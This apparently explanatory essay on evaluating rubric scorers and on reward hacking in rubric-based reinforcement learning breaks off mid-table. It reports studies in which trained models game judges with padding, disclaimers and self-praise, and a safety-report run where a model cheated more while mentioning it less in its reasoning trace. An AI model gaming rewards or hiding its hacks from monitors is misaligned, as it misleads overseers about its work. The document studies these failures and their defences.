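An evaluator can measure how well a rubric and its scorer respond to truth with a *matched-pair test*. It starts with a sound argument. The evaluator changes one premise to make it false and leaves the rest of the prose alone. The scorer marks both versions separately, without knowing that they are a pair, and the evaluator counts how often the sound version scores higher. Here is a sound argument that could be used in such a test:

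> 97 is prime. It is not divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7, and any number from 2 to 100 with no such divisor is prime.

Changing 97 to 91 makes both the premise about divisors and the claim false. The length, tone and parts of the argument stay the same, so they can't explain a difference in marks.

Suppose the evaluator tests 200 pairs, with no ties, and the sound version scores higher in 112 of them. The rate is 56 per cent, while a scorer who ignored truth would average 50 per cent. The 95 per cent interval shows how much the rate could vary by chance:

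> standard error = √(0.56 × 0.44 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.035
>
> interval = 0.56 ± 1.96 × 0.035 ≈ 0.49 to 0.63

The interval runs from 49 to 63 per cent, which includes 50, so the scorer may be doing no better than chance. At the same rate over 800 pairs, the interval would run from 53 to 59 per cent. That would rule out chance, but the false version would still win 44 per cent of the time.

Ties need a separate count. If nobody checks accuracy, the ten-criterion sheet will give many pairs identical marks. A rate calculated only from the remaining pairs would hide that the scorer had missed most of the errors.

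#### Harmless edits

The test also needs pairs in which the edit changes nothing important, because a judge that reacts to every edit would notice every false premise and still be useless. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) therefore combines edits that should reverse a verdict with paraphrases and layout changes that should not. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, the seven judges kept their verdict on 94.5 per cent of harmless edits but changed it on only 31.9 per cent of the edits that made a claim go further. A test using only the harmless edits would have greatly overrated them.

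Someone has to check that each edit has its intended effect. In the same study, three people compared the original and edited sentences without knowing which was which. A majority confirmed 246 of the 288 edits meant to make a claim go further. Padding was hard to write because phrases such as "as is well known" look like filler but add a claim.

#### Changing a fact without leaving clues

*Can We Trust the Judges?* (Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to produce many false versions of correct answers. A language model paraphrases a correct answer and then changes more and more of its facts over four stages, while keeping the prose fluent. An evaluator can then see whether a scorer gives lower marks as the errors accumulate. In the paper's 2025 experiments, methods that split an answer into claims and compared them with a reference did this better than language-model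 judges.

A scorer who knew no history could spot the error in the first false version of their published example. The correct text says that the United States adopted the Declaration of Independence on 4 July 1776, and that Congress had voted for independence two days earlier, on 2 July. The false version moves the adoption to 5 August but keeps "two days earlier, on July 2", so the dates contradict each other. To test for truth, the evaluator has to change every detail that depends on the altered fact.

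#### Catching the error for the right reason

A scorer can also mark the false version down for a bad reason. Shah and colleagues counted an outdated citation as caught only if the judge said that a newer document had replaced it. If they had counted any objection, three of their four judges would have seemed to reject about two in five correct answers in one group, even though those objections had nothing to do with whether the document was current.

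They also included correct answers that looked like errors. In one type, the answer cited the same old document, but the question was about a date before the document was replaced, so the citation was correct. In a pilot, one open model would have looked like one of the better judges based on outdated citations alone, since it caught 42 of 48, but it objected to the correct citations about as often.

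### Reasoning with missing grounds

An argument can also reach the right answer without giving the support the task requires. *RGDT-Bench* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, September 2026) studied this in decisions that apply written rules to a case, such as whether a contract permits something. Six open models wrote 86,784 answers with reasoning traces. The researchers counted a trace as complete if it stated every judgement the decision required, based each one on the right rule and evidence, and combined them correctly.

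On average, 40.2 per cent of the correct answers lacked some of the required grounds. The share ranged from 24.8 per cent for the best model to 76.7 per cent for the worst. Telling the models to cover every condition reduced the average by only about two percentage points.

The researchers then tested whether 18 existing evaluators, including 15 language-model judges, could tell complete reasoning from incomplete. They reported the results as *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that an evaluator scores a randomly chosen complete answer higher than a randomly chosen incomplete one. If two complete answers score 0.9 and 0.6, and two incomplete ones score 0.7 and 0.2, the complete answer scores higher in three of the four pairings of a complete answer with an incomplete one, so AUROC is 75 per cent. Random scoring would give 50 per cent, as in the matched-pair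 test, but here the two answers in a pair can differ in length, style and even subject.

On correct answers alone, the best of the 18 evaluators reached an AUROC of only 57.26 per cent. GPT-6.1 Sol reached 55.99 per cent on these answers and 70.54 per cent when the test also included wrong ones. Much of its apparent skill at judging reasoning therefore seems to have come from recognising wrong answers.

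Zhao and colleagues also trained a model to recognise complete reasoning. It reached 69.24 per cent on correct answers, compared with 58.87 per cent for a version trained only on whether answers were right. The improvement is substantial, although part of it may come from learning what this benchmark counts as complete. The specially trained model was still far from reliable, identifying only about a third of the correct answers that had incomplete reasoning at the threshold the researchers used.

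The researchers acknowledge that reasoning can be incomplete even when every stated step is correct. Suppose a permit requires three conditions and an application fails the first. "The first condition fails, so the city must refuse" is true and sufficient, but it would count as incomplete if the task required a judgement on all three. In another of their examples, a model is right to reject a claim but cites a missed deadline that a valid waiver had excused. That reasoning also counts as incomplete, although it relies on a bad ground. The 40.2 per cent combines harmless omissions with serious mistakes, so it is not the share of correct answers that rest on false reasoning.

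## What happens when a model is trained to satisfy the rubric

When an evaluator only grades finished answers, a false argument may get too high a mark, but the mark doesn't change how the model writes. Developers also use rubric marks as a *reward*, a number the model is trained to increase. The model then learns to write more of whatever gets high marks, including anything graders mark too highly.

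### From marks to a reward

Developers call this kind of training reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to the same question, a judge marks them, and the training program adjusts the model to make the higher-scoring answers more likely. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, turn a judge's yes-or-no marks into a reward with this formula:

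> reward = (weights of good criteria met + weights of bad criteria avoided) ÷ (all weights, ignoring minus signs)

The bike-lane rubric has good criteria worth 10, 6 and 4 points and a penalty of 8 for a wrong injury figure. A response that meets the first and third criteria and avoids the error scores (10 + 4 + 8) ÷ 28, or 0.79. The same response with a wrong figure scores 14 ÷ 28, or 0.50. A blank response scores 8 ÷ 28, or 0.29, because it contains no wrong figure.

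A common training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), then compares each answer with the others in its group:

> advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training makes an answer with a positive advantage more likely. Suppose a model writes four equally good arguments for bike lanes. Three get 16 points on the ten-criterion sheet, and the fourth gets 19 because it adds the harmless rebuttal "unless nobody uses them". The average is 16.75 and the standard deviation is 1.30, so the fourth answer's advantage is (19 − 16.75) / 1.30 = 1.73. If the rebuttal had earned only 1 point, the advantage would still have been 1.73, because the standard deviation would have shrunk in proportion. When answers are otherwise equal, even a trivial difference in points determines which one the model learns to favor.

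### Why the gap grows

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe a judge's mark as a sum:

> mark = true quality + the judge's biases + random error

Training can raise a model's score by improving its answers or by making them appeal more to biases in the scoring. *Reward hacking* occurs when the score rises without the improvement it was meant to measure. Early in training, the answers often improve and appeal more to the biases at the same time. Later, real improvements become harder to find, while another heading or disclaimer is still very easy to add.

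Perelman had to work out what the essay-scoring program e-rater rewarded, whereas a model in training learns what its judge rewards by trial and error over many thousands of answers.

### TRACE as a reward

Kim and Yang used TRACE, their score for the pattern of Toulmin's parts in a reasoning trace, as a reward to train a small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, on the arithmetic problems in GSM8K. When TRACE was the only reward, the traces shrank to a single claim with minimal evidence and no hedging. Such traces score well under TRACE's formula. The two-sentence bike-lane argument got a perfect 1.00, and adding a hedge would have lowered its score.

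The researchers then added a reward for length. The model wrote longer traces that were well structured but factually irrelevant. TRACE can't detect this irrelevance because it never compares what the sentences are about. Kim and Yang call these experiments preliminary and give no figures for them.

The version that worked also rewarded correct answers:

> reward = 2 × (1 if the answer is right, 0 if wrong) + TRACE score + length reward

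The length reward is 0.5 for a trace of five sentences and about 0.9 for one of 30, and it never reaches 1. TRACE and length together add up to less than 2, so every right answer received a higher reward than every wrong one. TRACE could change the ranking only among right answers or among wrong ones.

| Training | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge (school science) |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 74.75% | 55.80% |
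| Accuracy and length rewards | 77.86% | 57.93% |
| Accuracy, length and TRACE rewards | 84.69% | 59.90% |

Adding TRACE raised scores by almost 7 points on GSM8K and by 2 points on ARC-Challenge, which the model had not trained on. This supports only the conclusion that rewarding structure can help a small model learn arithmetic when its answers are also checked against a key. Kim and Yang report no repeat runs, so it is unclear how much the results would vary. They also did not test a simpler extra reward, such as a penalty for hesitating words, so Toulmin's parts may not be the reason for the gain. Because they measured only final answers, the experiment does not show that the reasoning became sounder.

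The result is least helpful for the open-ended questions that motivated TRACE. These questions have no answer key, so the accuracy reward can't be used, and training on the other two rewards alone produced irrelevant reasoning.

### Credits that better judges reject

Many developers instead train on rubrics that a language-model judge applies. Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI, an AI data company, studied what happens when that judge makes mistakes. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on about 12,500 medical questions and, separately, on about 19,800 science questions, each with its own rubric. For each subject, they trained the model once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B.

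A panel of three more capable models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) marked the same answers with the same rubrics but had no influence on training. Every 25 training steps, the researchers identified the criteria that the training judge had begun to mark as met, then calculated what share of these new credits, by weight, all three panel members rejected.

| | Weak judge | Strong judge |
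|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training, medical | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| Agreement with the panel before training, science | 75.8% | 92.1% |
| New credits rejected, medical | 39%, rising to 65% | 15–21%, with no upward trend |
| New credits rejected, science | 63%, rising to 75% | 19–28%, with no upward trend |

By the end of medical training with the weak judge, about two thirds of the model's new credits were ones no panel member would have given. Some of these would occur without hacking, because an inconsistent judge sometimes credits what it rejected before, even when the answer hasn't improved. The rise during training is therefore better evidence of hacking than the starting level. The figures may be too low, since a credit counted as wrong only if the whole panel rejected it.

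A separate test on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, gave similar results. The original model scored 0.214. The model trained with the weak judge peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and fell to 0.277 by step 450, although its marks from the weak judge kept rising. The model trained with the strong judge reached 0.316. Using a model larger than 7B did not prevent the problem. Versions with two and four times as many parameters began with about the same share of rejected credits under the weak judge, and that share rose by about as much.

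### Three kinds of judge error

The two training judges gave 53,447 credits that the panel rejected. The researchers had one language model describe what went wrong in each case and another sort the descriptions into three groups. The bike-lane examples in the table are illustrations.

| Error | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a criterion as the whole | 36.0% | The criterion requires the injury figures and their source, and the text gives only the figures |
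| Treating something implied as stated | 34.6% | The criterion requires a warning about ambulances, and the text says only that the lanes "affect traffic" |
| Matching too loosely | 29.4% | The criterion requires the fall in injuries, and the text gives the fall in collisions |

The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the types of error occurred in almost the same proportions. Both judges had instructions to reject a criterion unless the answer met every part of it. Writing criteria that each test one thing would probably help more than repeating that instruction, because in nearly a third of all errors the judge accepted an answer that met only one of two requirements.

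Scorers using the ten-criterion sheet are not supposed to supply a missing warrant, but the second kind of error suggests that a language-model judge would sometimes do so anyway. A model trained to score well on the sheet could then learn to hint at warrants instead of stating them.

### Knowing when to stop

Running three expensive judges throughout training is often impractical, so Mahmoud and colleagues devised a check that uses only the model itself. They put the rubric in the model's instructions and had it write ten answers to each question. They then measured how likely the model was to write those answers without the rubric. As training succeeds, that probability should move closer to the probability with the rubric.

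This measure followed the panel's marks closely, with correlations from 0.91 to 0.97 in the four main runs, and it always peaked within 100 steps of them. Under the weak judge, both peaked partway through training, while the training judge's marks were still at or near their highest when training ended. A developer could use the measure to decide when to stop training. But it measures how well the model has absorbed the rubric, so it can't show whether the rubric rewards the wrong things.

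Showing the model the rubric also raised its score more than training it with the weak judge did. The panel gave the original model 0.75 when its instructions included the medical criteria. The trained model, answering without the criteria, never scored above 0.38. Many of the criteria were evidently easy to meet when they were included in the instructions.

### A strong judge and worse answers

A judge can apply a rubric correctly and still reward bad answers if the rubric leaves out something important. To test for this, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the original model's answers with those of the model trained on medical questions using the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of the questions when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4 per cent when it did not.

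The panel also rated several qualities from 1 to 7 without using the rubrics:

| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Only completeness improved. The trained model's answers were nearly three times as long, growing from about 2,100 characters to 5,800.

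The makeup of the rubrics probably explains this. Presence criteria made up 90.2 per cent of their weight, criteria that penalised errors or unwanted content made up 8.6 per cent, and criteria that required a judge to check whether the answer was correct made up 3.6 per cent. During training, the share of presence criteria that the model met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 per cent, while the share of other criteria it met fell from 51.6 to 49.6 per cent. The largest gain, from 25.6 to 60.4 per cent, was on safety disclaimers, which the model could add to almost any answer.

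Many of the presence criteria required specific facts, such as that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass during pregnancy, and these made up nearly half the total weight. A model can't earn that credit by making something up. But each criterion checks only for its own fact, so the model loses nothing under it by adding three false statements while guessing at another criterion.

Factual correctness fell partly because the answers got longer. The rating depended on the number of errors, with five or more earning a 1, so a long answer could rate worse than a short one even if the same share of its statements were false. When the researchers compared answers to the same question at different stages of training, those that met more presence criteria tended to contain more false claims, but the share of claims that were false was no larger. The extra false claims still matter because a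 patient could act on any of them.

The comparison without rubrics wasn't entirely neutral either. The judges were instructed to pay special attention to factual errors and to rate a long list with several mistakes below a shorter, accurate answer. That is a sensible standard for medical advice, but it probably increased the preference for the original model. No doctors took part in this comparison, and the researchers ran each training configuration only once. They also say their evidence about presence criteria is correlational, because they did not train a model on a rubric with a different balance.

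A stronger judge reduced the harm. In science, the overall rating fell by 1.65 points after training with the weak judge and by 0.31 after training with the strong one.

These rubrics were specific to each question and did not include Toulmin's parts or Paul and Elder's standards, so applying the results to those frameworks is an inference. It seems reasonable for Toulmin's parts, which are all presence criteria and account for 18 of the 30 points on the ten-criterion sheet. They may even be easier to exploit than the medical criteria, because any fact counts as grounds, while a medical criterion often requires a particular fact. The sheet's rows for relevance, logic and accuracy could limit this exploitation, but only if the judge scores them accurately.

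### Planting a bias in the judge

The medical experiments can't show which of a judge's biases a model exploits, because a real judge has many at once. Wang and colleagues built a test environment, CHERRL, in which they could choose the bias. One judge marked each answer against the rubric, and another added a bonus of 0.5 if it found a planted feature. The model trained on the total, but the researchers could track the rubric mark and the bonus separately.

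The planted features were certain words, phrases of blessing, self-praise, and a particular format. The researchers tested each one with Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on instruction-following tasks and medical questions. Six of the eight runs produced reward hacking, as the total score rose while the rubric score stalled or fell. The model did not learn to exploit blessings in instruction following or the special format in medicine, perhaps because it rarely wrote them there by chance.

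The researchers dated the start of hacking to the step when two measures had both passed set thresholds: the gap between the total and the rubric mark, and the feature's frequency in high-scoring answers. They also calculated an odds ratio from the first 60 steps, before any hacking. A ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in successful answers than in unsuccessful ones, and a ratio below 1 means the reverse. The last column shows scores on a standard benchmark for each task.

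| Task | Planted feature | Hacking began at step | Odds ratio | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | None | – | – | 33.3 |
| | Certain words | 116 | 1.09 | 27.3 |
| | Format | 301 | 0.86 | 27.3 |
| | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 | 23.7 |
| Medicine | None | – | – | 47.4 |
| | Blessings | 68 | 1.02 | 43.2 |
| | Certain words | 91 | 0.91 | 44.4 |
| | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 | 36.1 |

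Before training, the model scored 31.7 on the instruction-following benchmark and 42.8 on the medical one. All three planted features left it below its starting score in instruction following, and self-praise did the same in medicine.

Within each task, the model exploited a feature sooner if the feature had appeared more often in good answers. Wang and colleagues suggest that training reinforces such features along with the good answers, which makes the features more common and easier to exploit. Changing the size of the bonus changed the timing but not this relationship. Three runs per task are too few to establish a rule, but if the pattern holds, Toulmin's parts could be especially easy to exploit, because good answers often contain real backing and real rebuttals. A criterion that rewards the presence of a qualifier works much like the planted bonus for certain words, except that the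 rubric's author included it on purpose.

Some of the damage did not show up when another language model did the checking. On Arena-Hard, where a judge compares answers in pairs, the model trained to praise its own instruction-following answers scored 10.5, compared with 8.5 for the model trained without a planted feature. The researchers suspect that the hacked style matched that judge's preferences. If so, a developer who uses a second judge to look for hacking may miss it.

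Comparing answers from different stages of training may be a better check. Wang and colleagues built a language-model agent that read the training logs without seeing the separate marks or being told which feature they had planted. It compared early answers with late ones, measured any pattern it suspected and estimated when the pattern had spread. The best version found hacking in all six runs, and its timing estimates were off by an average of 20 steps. Simpler monitors that read each step in isolation missed the hacking in three of the six. An answer that calls itself excellent looks like a quirk on its own, but the pattern is easy to recognise when a thousand answers do the same after step 478.

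### Dropping criteria at random

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested a way to make rubrics harder to exploit. Several of them also work at Scale AI, so this is not a fully independent check on Mahmoud and colleagues' findings. *Rubric Dropout* argues that a fixed rubric gives the model a fixed target. If "well organised" appears in many rubrics, a model that starts every answer with a neat bulleted summary can earn that credit almost everywhere. The proposed method ignores a random share of the criteria at each training step. It scores all answers to the same question against the same reduced rubric, so their rewards remain comparable.

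They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on medical and science rubrics, again with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, they tested the models on questions from other datasets and had both GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, mark the answers. Without dropout, the largest model's medical score from Claude peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and then fell, while its score from GPT-4o-mini kept rising to 72 per cent. Late in training, the science answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every one ran to the length limit.

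The table shows the stronger judge's scores as percentages. The dropout columns and the column before them show averages over steps 400 to 600, and the last column shows the highest score reached without dropout.

| Model and test | No dropout | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped | Peak without dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medical | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 31.2 |
| 8B, science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 | 67.5 |
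| 4B, medical | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 27.9 |
| 4B, science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 | 63.2 |
| 1.7B, medical | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 19.8 |
| 1.7B, science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 | 50.3 |

Dropout raised the late scores by up to 3 points in medicine and 7 in science, but it only slowed the decline. The largest model's science score fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with half the criteria dropped. In every row, stopping an ordinary run at its peak would have produced a better model than continuing with dropout. Because the peak is a single high point on an uneven curve, this comparison slightly overstates the benefit of stopping there, but in science the difference is more than 10 points. Finding the peak requires a better judge, which cost about 20 times as much as GPT-4o-mini but had to mark only occasional tests.

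Dropping criteria works less well when several reward the same thing. If two criteria both reward an organised answer and each has a 50 per cent chance of being dropped, both disappear only 25 per cent of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried dropping similar criteria as a group, which improved the results further at every model size and in both subjects. A method called POW3R, which gives more weight to the criteria that best distinguish between answers, did worse than leaving the rubric unchanged, with a late medical score of 27.0. The model may have been learning to exploit those criteria.

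A general framework is an extreme case of the fixed target because it uses the same criteria for every question. A model that learned to end each answer with an empty "unless" clause would score higher on every question. Dropout might make the reward for that habit less reliable, but the researchers' analysis shows that it leaves the relative importance of the criteria unchanged on average. Accuracy would still carry a tenth of the weight on the ten-criterion sheet, and if half the criteria were dropped at each step, accuracy would be left out of the score about half the time.

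### When the reward reaches the reasoning trace

Developers often read a model's reasoning trace to check whether the model is cheating. Rewarding or penalizing the model based on its trace can make the trace less useful for this.

In a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, that put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. During the run, words associated with reward hacking became 61 per cent less common, while signs of hacking in the solutions became 26 per cent more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent, so it seems to have cheated more while writing about it less. In a comparable run with the reasoning hidden from the training process, the model mentioned hacking about as often at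 the end as at the beginning, which suggests that the pressure made the model less likely to mention its hacks.

Because TRACE lowers the score for doubts and self-checks, using it as a reward also discourages a model from writing them in its trace. A model could raise its score either by resolving its doubts or by not writing them down. Kim and Yang did not test which happened in their GSM8K experiment. Google measured mentions of reward hacking, not expressions of doubt, so its result may not apply here. But a developer who wants to keep reading traces for signs of trouble would be safer applying the rubric only to the justification.

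## Adding truth checks to the rubric

On the ten-criterion sheet, the false argument that 91 is prime scored 27 points and the correct reply scored 18. A model trained on a rubric made up mostly of presence criteria learns to write more text like the false argument. The table lists ways to repair such a rubric, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Repair | Effect on the argument about 91 | What it can still miss |
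|---|---|---|
| Check each claim against a source | A list of primes contradicts "91 is prime" | True statements that mislead together |
| Check each step | The rule about divisors fails for 49 | Errors that the judge shares |
| Add criteria that name expected errors | "Does the text forget to test 7?" | Errors nobody expected |
| Penalise false content | The argument loses points for its claim | A text that earns the points back elsewhere |
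| Require a minimum accuracy mark | The total falls to 0 | Errors that the accuracy check missed |
| Use a calculation or a proof checker | Dividing 91 by 7 gives 13 | A poor explanation |

### Checking each claim against a source

In the usual method, a language model splits the text into single statements, a search finds passages relevant to each one, and a judge compares the statement with the passages. A bike-lane argument might contain the statements "injuries fell on the trial streets" and "they fell by 40 per cent". The city's records would support the first and contradict the second.

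Judges can be good at deciding whether retrieved evidence supports an answer. In a test of *FineVerify* (2026), a method for checking answers found by searching the web, human reviewers agreed with 114 of 118 such judgements by GPT-5-mini and 142 of 148 by Gemini 3 Flash, or about 96 per cent overall. Judges did much worse in Verma's test of legal citations, where the wrong page was usually about the right topic, so judges that do well on one kind of evidence may not do well on another.

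The check is still needed when the writer has the source. *GauntletScore* (2026) cites an October 2026 leaderboard that tested how well models summarised a document they were given. Even the latest models from four leading developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, added claims that the document did not support, with hallucination rates of 6.5 to 19.2 per cent. *GauntletScore* describes a checker that puts each part of a claim to more than one independent reader and stores their answers with the source passages, so anyone who disputes a verdict can trace it.

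Many statements can't be confirmed or contradicted from available sources. *LLMPEDIA* (2026) audited 20,092 claims from encyclopedia articles written by language models. As the subjects became more obscure, the share of claims that sources confirmed fell from 94 to 56 per cent, but the share they contradicted stayed below 2 per cent. *LLMPEDIA* concludes that the model was not asserting more falsehoods about obscure subjects. That may be right, but some of the unverifiable claims could also be false. A rubric therefore needs a third mark, "cannot be checked". Without it, a grader would have to count these claims as false, which penalises writers for choosing obscure subjects, or as true, which lets invented facts pass.

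Checking statements one at a time also misses what they imply together. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, built a test from 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes. A language model split each summary into events, an algorithm shuffled them, and the model wrote a coherent story with the events in their new order. Every event came from the summary, but the new order suggested false causes. Similarly, if injuries on Mill Road fell before the city built the lanes, a writer could make the lanes look effective by reversing the order.

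FactScore, which checks each small fact separately, had an AUROC of 50.45 per cent on this test, about the same as guessing. GPT-4o-mini did better when it judged the whole text at once, but reached only 64.23 per cent. Zheng and colleagues improved on claim-by-claim methods by more than 8 per cent when they also checked the order of events. The models are from 2025 or earlier and newer ones may do better, but a method that checks each fact alone will have this weakness whichever model runs it.

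Splitting the text can introduce errors. For example, "Injuries fell, but only on busy streets" becomes a different claim if the splitter drops the second half. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, calls the evidence on splitting mixed because the gains in accuracy come with added noise.

### Checking each step

A source check tests the facts in an argument, but the steps between them can also be wrong. In mathematics, models sometimes write several confused lines and then jump to the right answer. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) call this jump a miracle step in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, and they suspect that the model has often memorised the answer. When they made a model answer without reasoning, the right answer was among its 64 most likely candidates for 83 per cent of the problems where it had made a miracle step.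 The figure was 63 per cent for problems where it had reached the right answer through other faulty reasoning.

Training that rewards only right answers also rewards these leaps. The researchers instead had Gemini 2.5 Pro write a rubric for each problem, with criteria such as an explicit link between one step and the next. They trained a small model to score whole solutions against these rubrics from 0 to 10, then used its scores to train another small model, Qwen3-4B-Base. The table compares the results with those from training on right answers alone. The first row shows the share of problems from a 2024 mathematics competition for which at least one of 1,024 attempts reached the right answer through reasoning that Gemini accepted.

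| | Trained on right answers | Trained on rubric scores |
|---|---|---|
| Problems solved with accepted reasoning | 26.7% | 62.6% |
| Miracle steps | 175 | 50 |
| Errors that did not affect the answer | 67 | 118 |

The rise in harmless errors is probably a side effect of longer solutions, which contain more steps that can go wrong. The scorer is a bigger concern because its F1 was only 0.693 at detecting solutions that had the right answer but flawed reasoning. Of the solutions it scored 10 out of 10, 17.6 per cent had this fault.

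The method also depends on a strong model to write the rubrics, and Mang and colleagues cannot separate the benefit of the rubrics from the benefit of Gemini's help. The scorer stays fixed during training, so it may score a good but unfamiliar approach too low. They tested the method only on mathematics.

Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) went further in *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* and rewarded each step separately. They first examined 1,000 solutions by a small model. In solutions with right answers, 18.2 per cent of the steps were wrong, and in solutions with wrong answers, 49.9 per cent of the steps were correct. A single mark for the whole solution rewards those wrong steps and penalises those correct ones.

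One of their examples gives two equations, x + 1/y = 3 and y + 1/x = 4, and asks for the value of xy + 1/(xy). The quick method is to multiply the equations:

> (x + 1/y)(y + 1/x) = xy + 2 + 1/(xy) = 12, so xy + 1/(xy) = 10

The rubric has criteria for multiplying the equations, expanding the product and isolating the answer. It also lists leaving out the 2 as a "pitfall", an error that loses points. A judge decides which criteria apply and assigns each one to a step, and only that step gains or loses the points. A separate reward depends on the final answer.

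Compared with an earlier method that combined the rubric marks into one reward, this raised average accuracy across six mathematics benchmarks from 68.96 to 72.53 per cent for an 8-billion-parameter model and from 73.06 to 75.81 per cent for a 32-billion-parameter one. The share of the smaller model's responses that kept restarting or rechecking their own work also fell, from 48.1 to 26.5 per cent.

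There is less evidence that the reasoning became sounder. On a set of 30 competition problems, the share of solutions with a right answer and no faulty step rose from 34.5 to 46.7 per cent, but that is only a change from 10 of 29 to 14 of 30. The judge also passed every step in three of the new model's solutions that had wrong answers, so it probably missed something in each.

Xie and colleagues compared their training judge with two of the researchers on 664 rubric items. The judge and the researchers agreed on whether an item applied in 89.3 per cent of cases (a kappa of 0.76), and on which step it belonged to in 80.7 per cent. The method requires a judge to assess every attempt during training, and a model that labels its steps with headings. It would be harder to use on an essay about bike lanes, which has no obvious steps.

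### Criteria that name the expected errors

The pitfall about the missing 2 is useful because it helps the judge find the error. *KWBench* (Maloo, 2026) applies the same idea to 223 professional tasks in areas such as contract negotiation, clinical pharmacy and fraud analysis. For each task, the rubric includes a prediction of how a competent-looking response would go wrong. In 74 per cent of the tasks, at least one mandatory criterion tests whether the response avoids a specific wrong answer.

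One task asks for a performance plan for a senior engineer whose behaviour has driven three colleagues to quit. The engineer has sued a previous employer and is the only person who understands three critical systems. A conventional plan would include goals like "participate in code reviews", but the engineer could claim in a lawsuit that colleagues refused to cooperate. One criterion therefore requires goals the engineer can meet alone. Another rules out peer feedback, which the engineer could call a conspiracy. Every leading model wrote a conventional plan and scored zero.

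Writing such criteria takes experts who know the usual mistakes, and an unexpected mistake gets through. A rubric writer can look for gaps by trying to cheat the rubric before anyone uses it. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, automated this with a loop:

1. A language model writes an answer that meets every criterion but fails the task.
2. A judge that cannot see the criteria confirms that the answer has a serious fault.
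3. Another copy of the model revises the rubric to catch the fault.
4. The revision stands only if the bad answer now loses points and a reviewer approves the new criteria.

The loop runs for up to seven rounds but stops early if three rounds in a row produce no revision. In the example where an answer put Paris in Asia and kept full marks, the repaired rubric also checks the continent.

The researchers tested the rubrics on nine sets of paired answers, one better than the other. Rubrics that a model wrote in one go favoured the better answer 70.11 per cent of the time. Repairing the rubrics raised this to 77.09 per cent, 3.12 points above the best competing method. A version that only described possible faults reached 71.69 per cent, so most of the gain depended on writing out complete bad answers. The repaired rubrics were hardly longer, with the average number of criteria on one benchmark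 rising from 4.36 to 4.66.

They also used the rubrics to train three small models, and the repaired ones gave the best result on 13 of 15 measures. The repair takes several rounds of model calls for every question, but it is done only once, before training. Its main weakness is that one model plays all the roles in the loop. If that model has a fact wrong, it may neither write the error as an attack nor recognise it as a fault. It can also wrongly confirm a fault, which can then end up in the rubric. Even after repair, the rubrics failed to favour the better answer in more than a fifth of cases.

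### Penalties and a minimum accuracy mark

A criterion that catches an error must also affect the total score. Xie and colleagues found some support for penalties when they examined 100 responses from training. Responses with wrong answers triggered 24.2 per cent of the pitfalls, compared with 2.5 per cent for responses with right answers. Training with pitfalls alone also led to slightly higher accuracy than training with only the criteria for key steps (71.97 per cent against 71.39 per cent), but a gap that small could be due to chance.

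The size of the penalty is hard to choose. On the ten-criterion sheet, taking 10 points off for a false claim would lower the score of the argument that 91 is prime from 27 to 17, just below the correct reply's 18. But if the correct reply had been only "91 is not prime", it would get 3 each for claim, clarity, relevance and accuracy, for a total of 12, and the false argument would again score higher.

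A minimum accuracy mark avoids this problem because no other points count until the text reaches it. Maloo uses a strict version, in which a response scores 0 if it fails any mandatory criterion. Otherwise:

> score = 0.40 + 0.35 × (share of "good-to-have" criteria met) + 0.25 × (share of "ideal" criteria met)

Each group has five criteria. A response that meets all five mandatory criteria, three good-to-have criteria and one ideal criterion scores 0.40 + 0.21 + 0.05 = 0.66. A response that fails one mandatory criterion and meets the other 14 criteria scores 0, although a simple average would give it 93 per cent.

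The best of the 16 models tested, Claude Opus 4.6, met all the mandatory criteria on 61 of 219 tasks, or 27.9 per cent. On the tasks where it scored 0, it still met about 60 per cent of the good-to-have criteria. Those responses would have received respectable scores if the points for each criterion had simply been added up.

A strict minimum also magnifies scoring mistakes. If a judge wrongly fails a satisfied criterion 5 per cent of the time, and the mistakes are independent, a perfect response passes all five mandatory criteria only 77 per cent of the time (0.95⁵). Maloo used a single judge and had no human professionals attempt the tasks, so some of the zeros may be due to a bad judgement or a debatable criterion.

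The ten-criterion sheet needs only one minimum: a text must get at least 2 for accuracy, which allows errors only if the claim does not depend on them. The rule changes the result for 91:

| | False argument | Correct reply |
|---|---|---|
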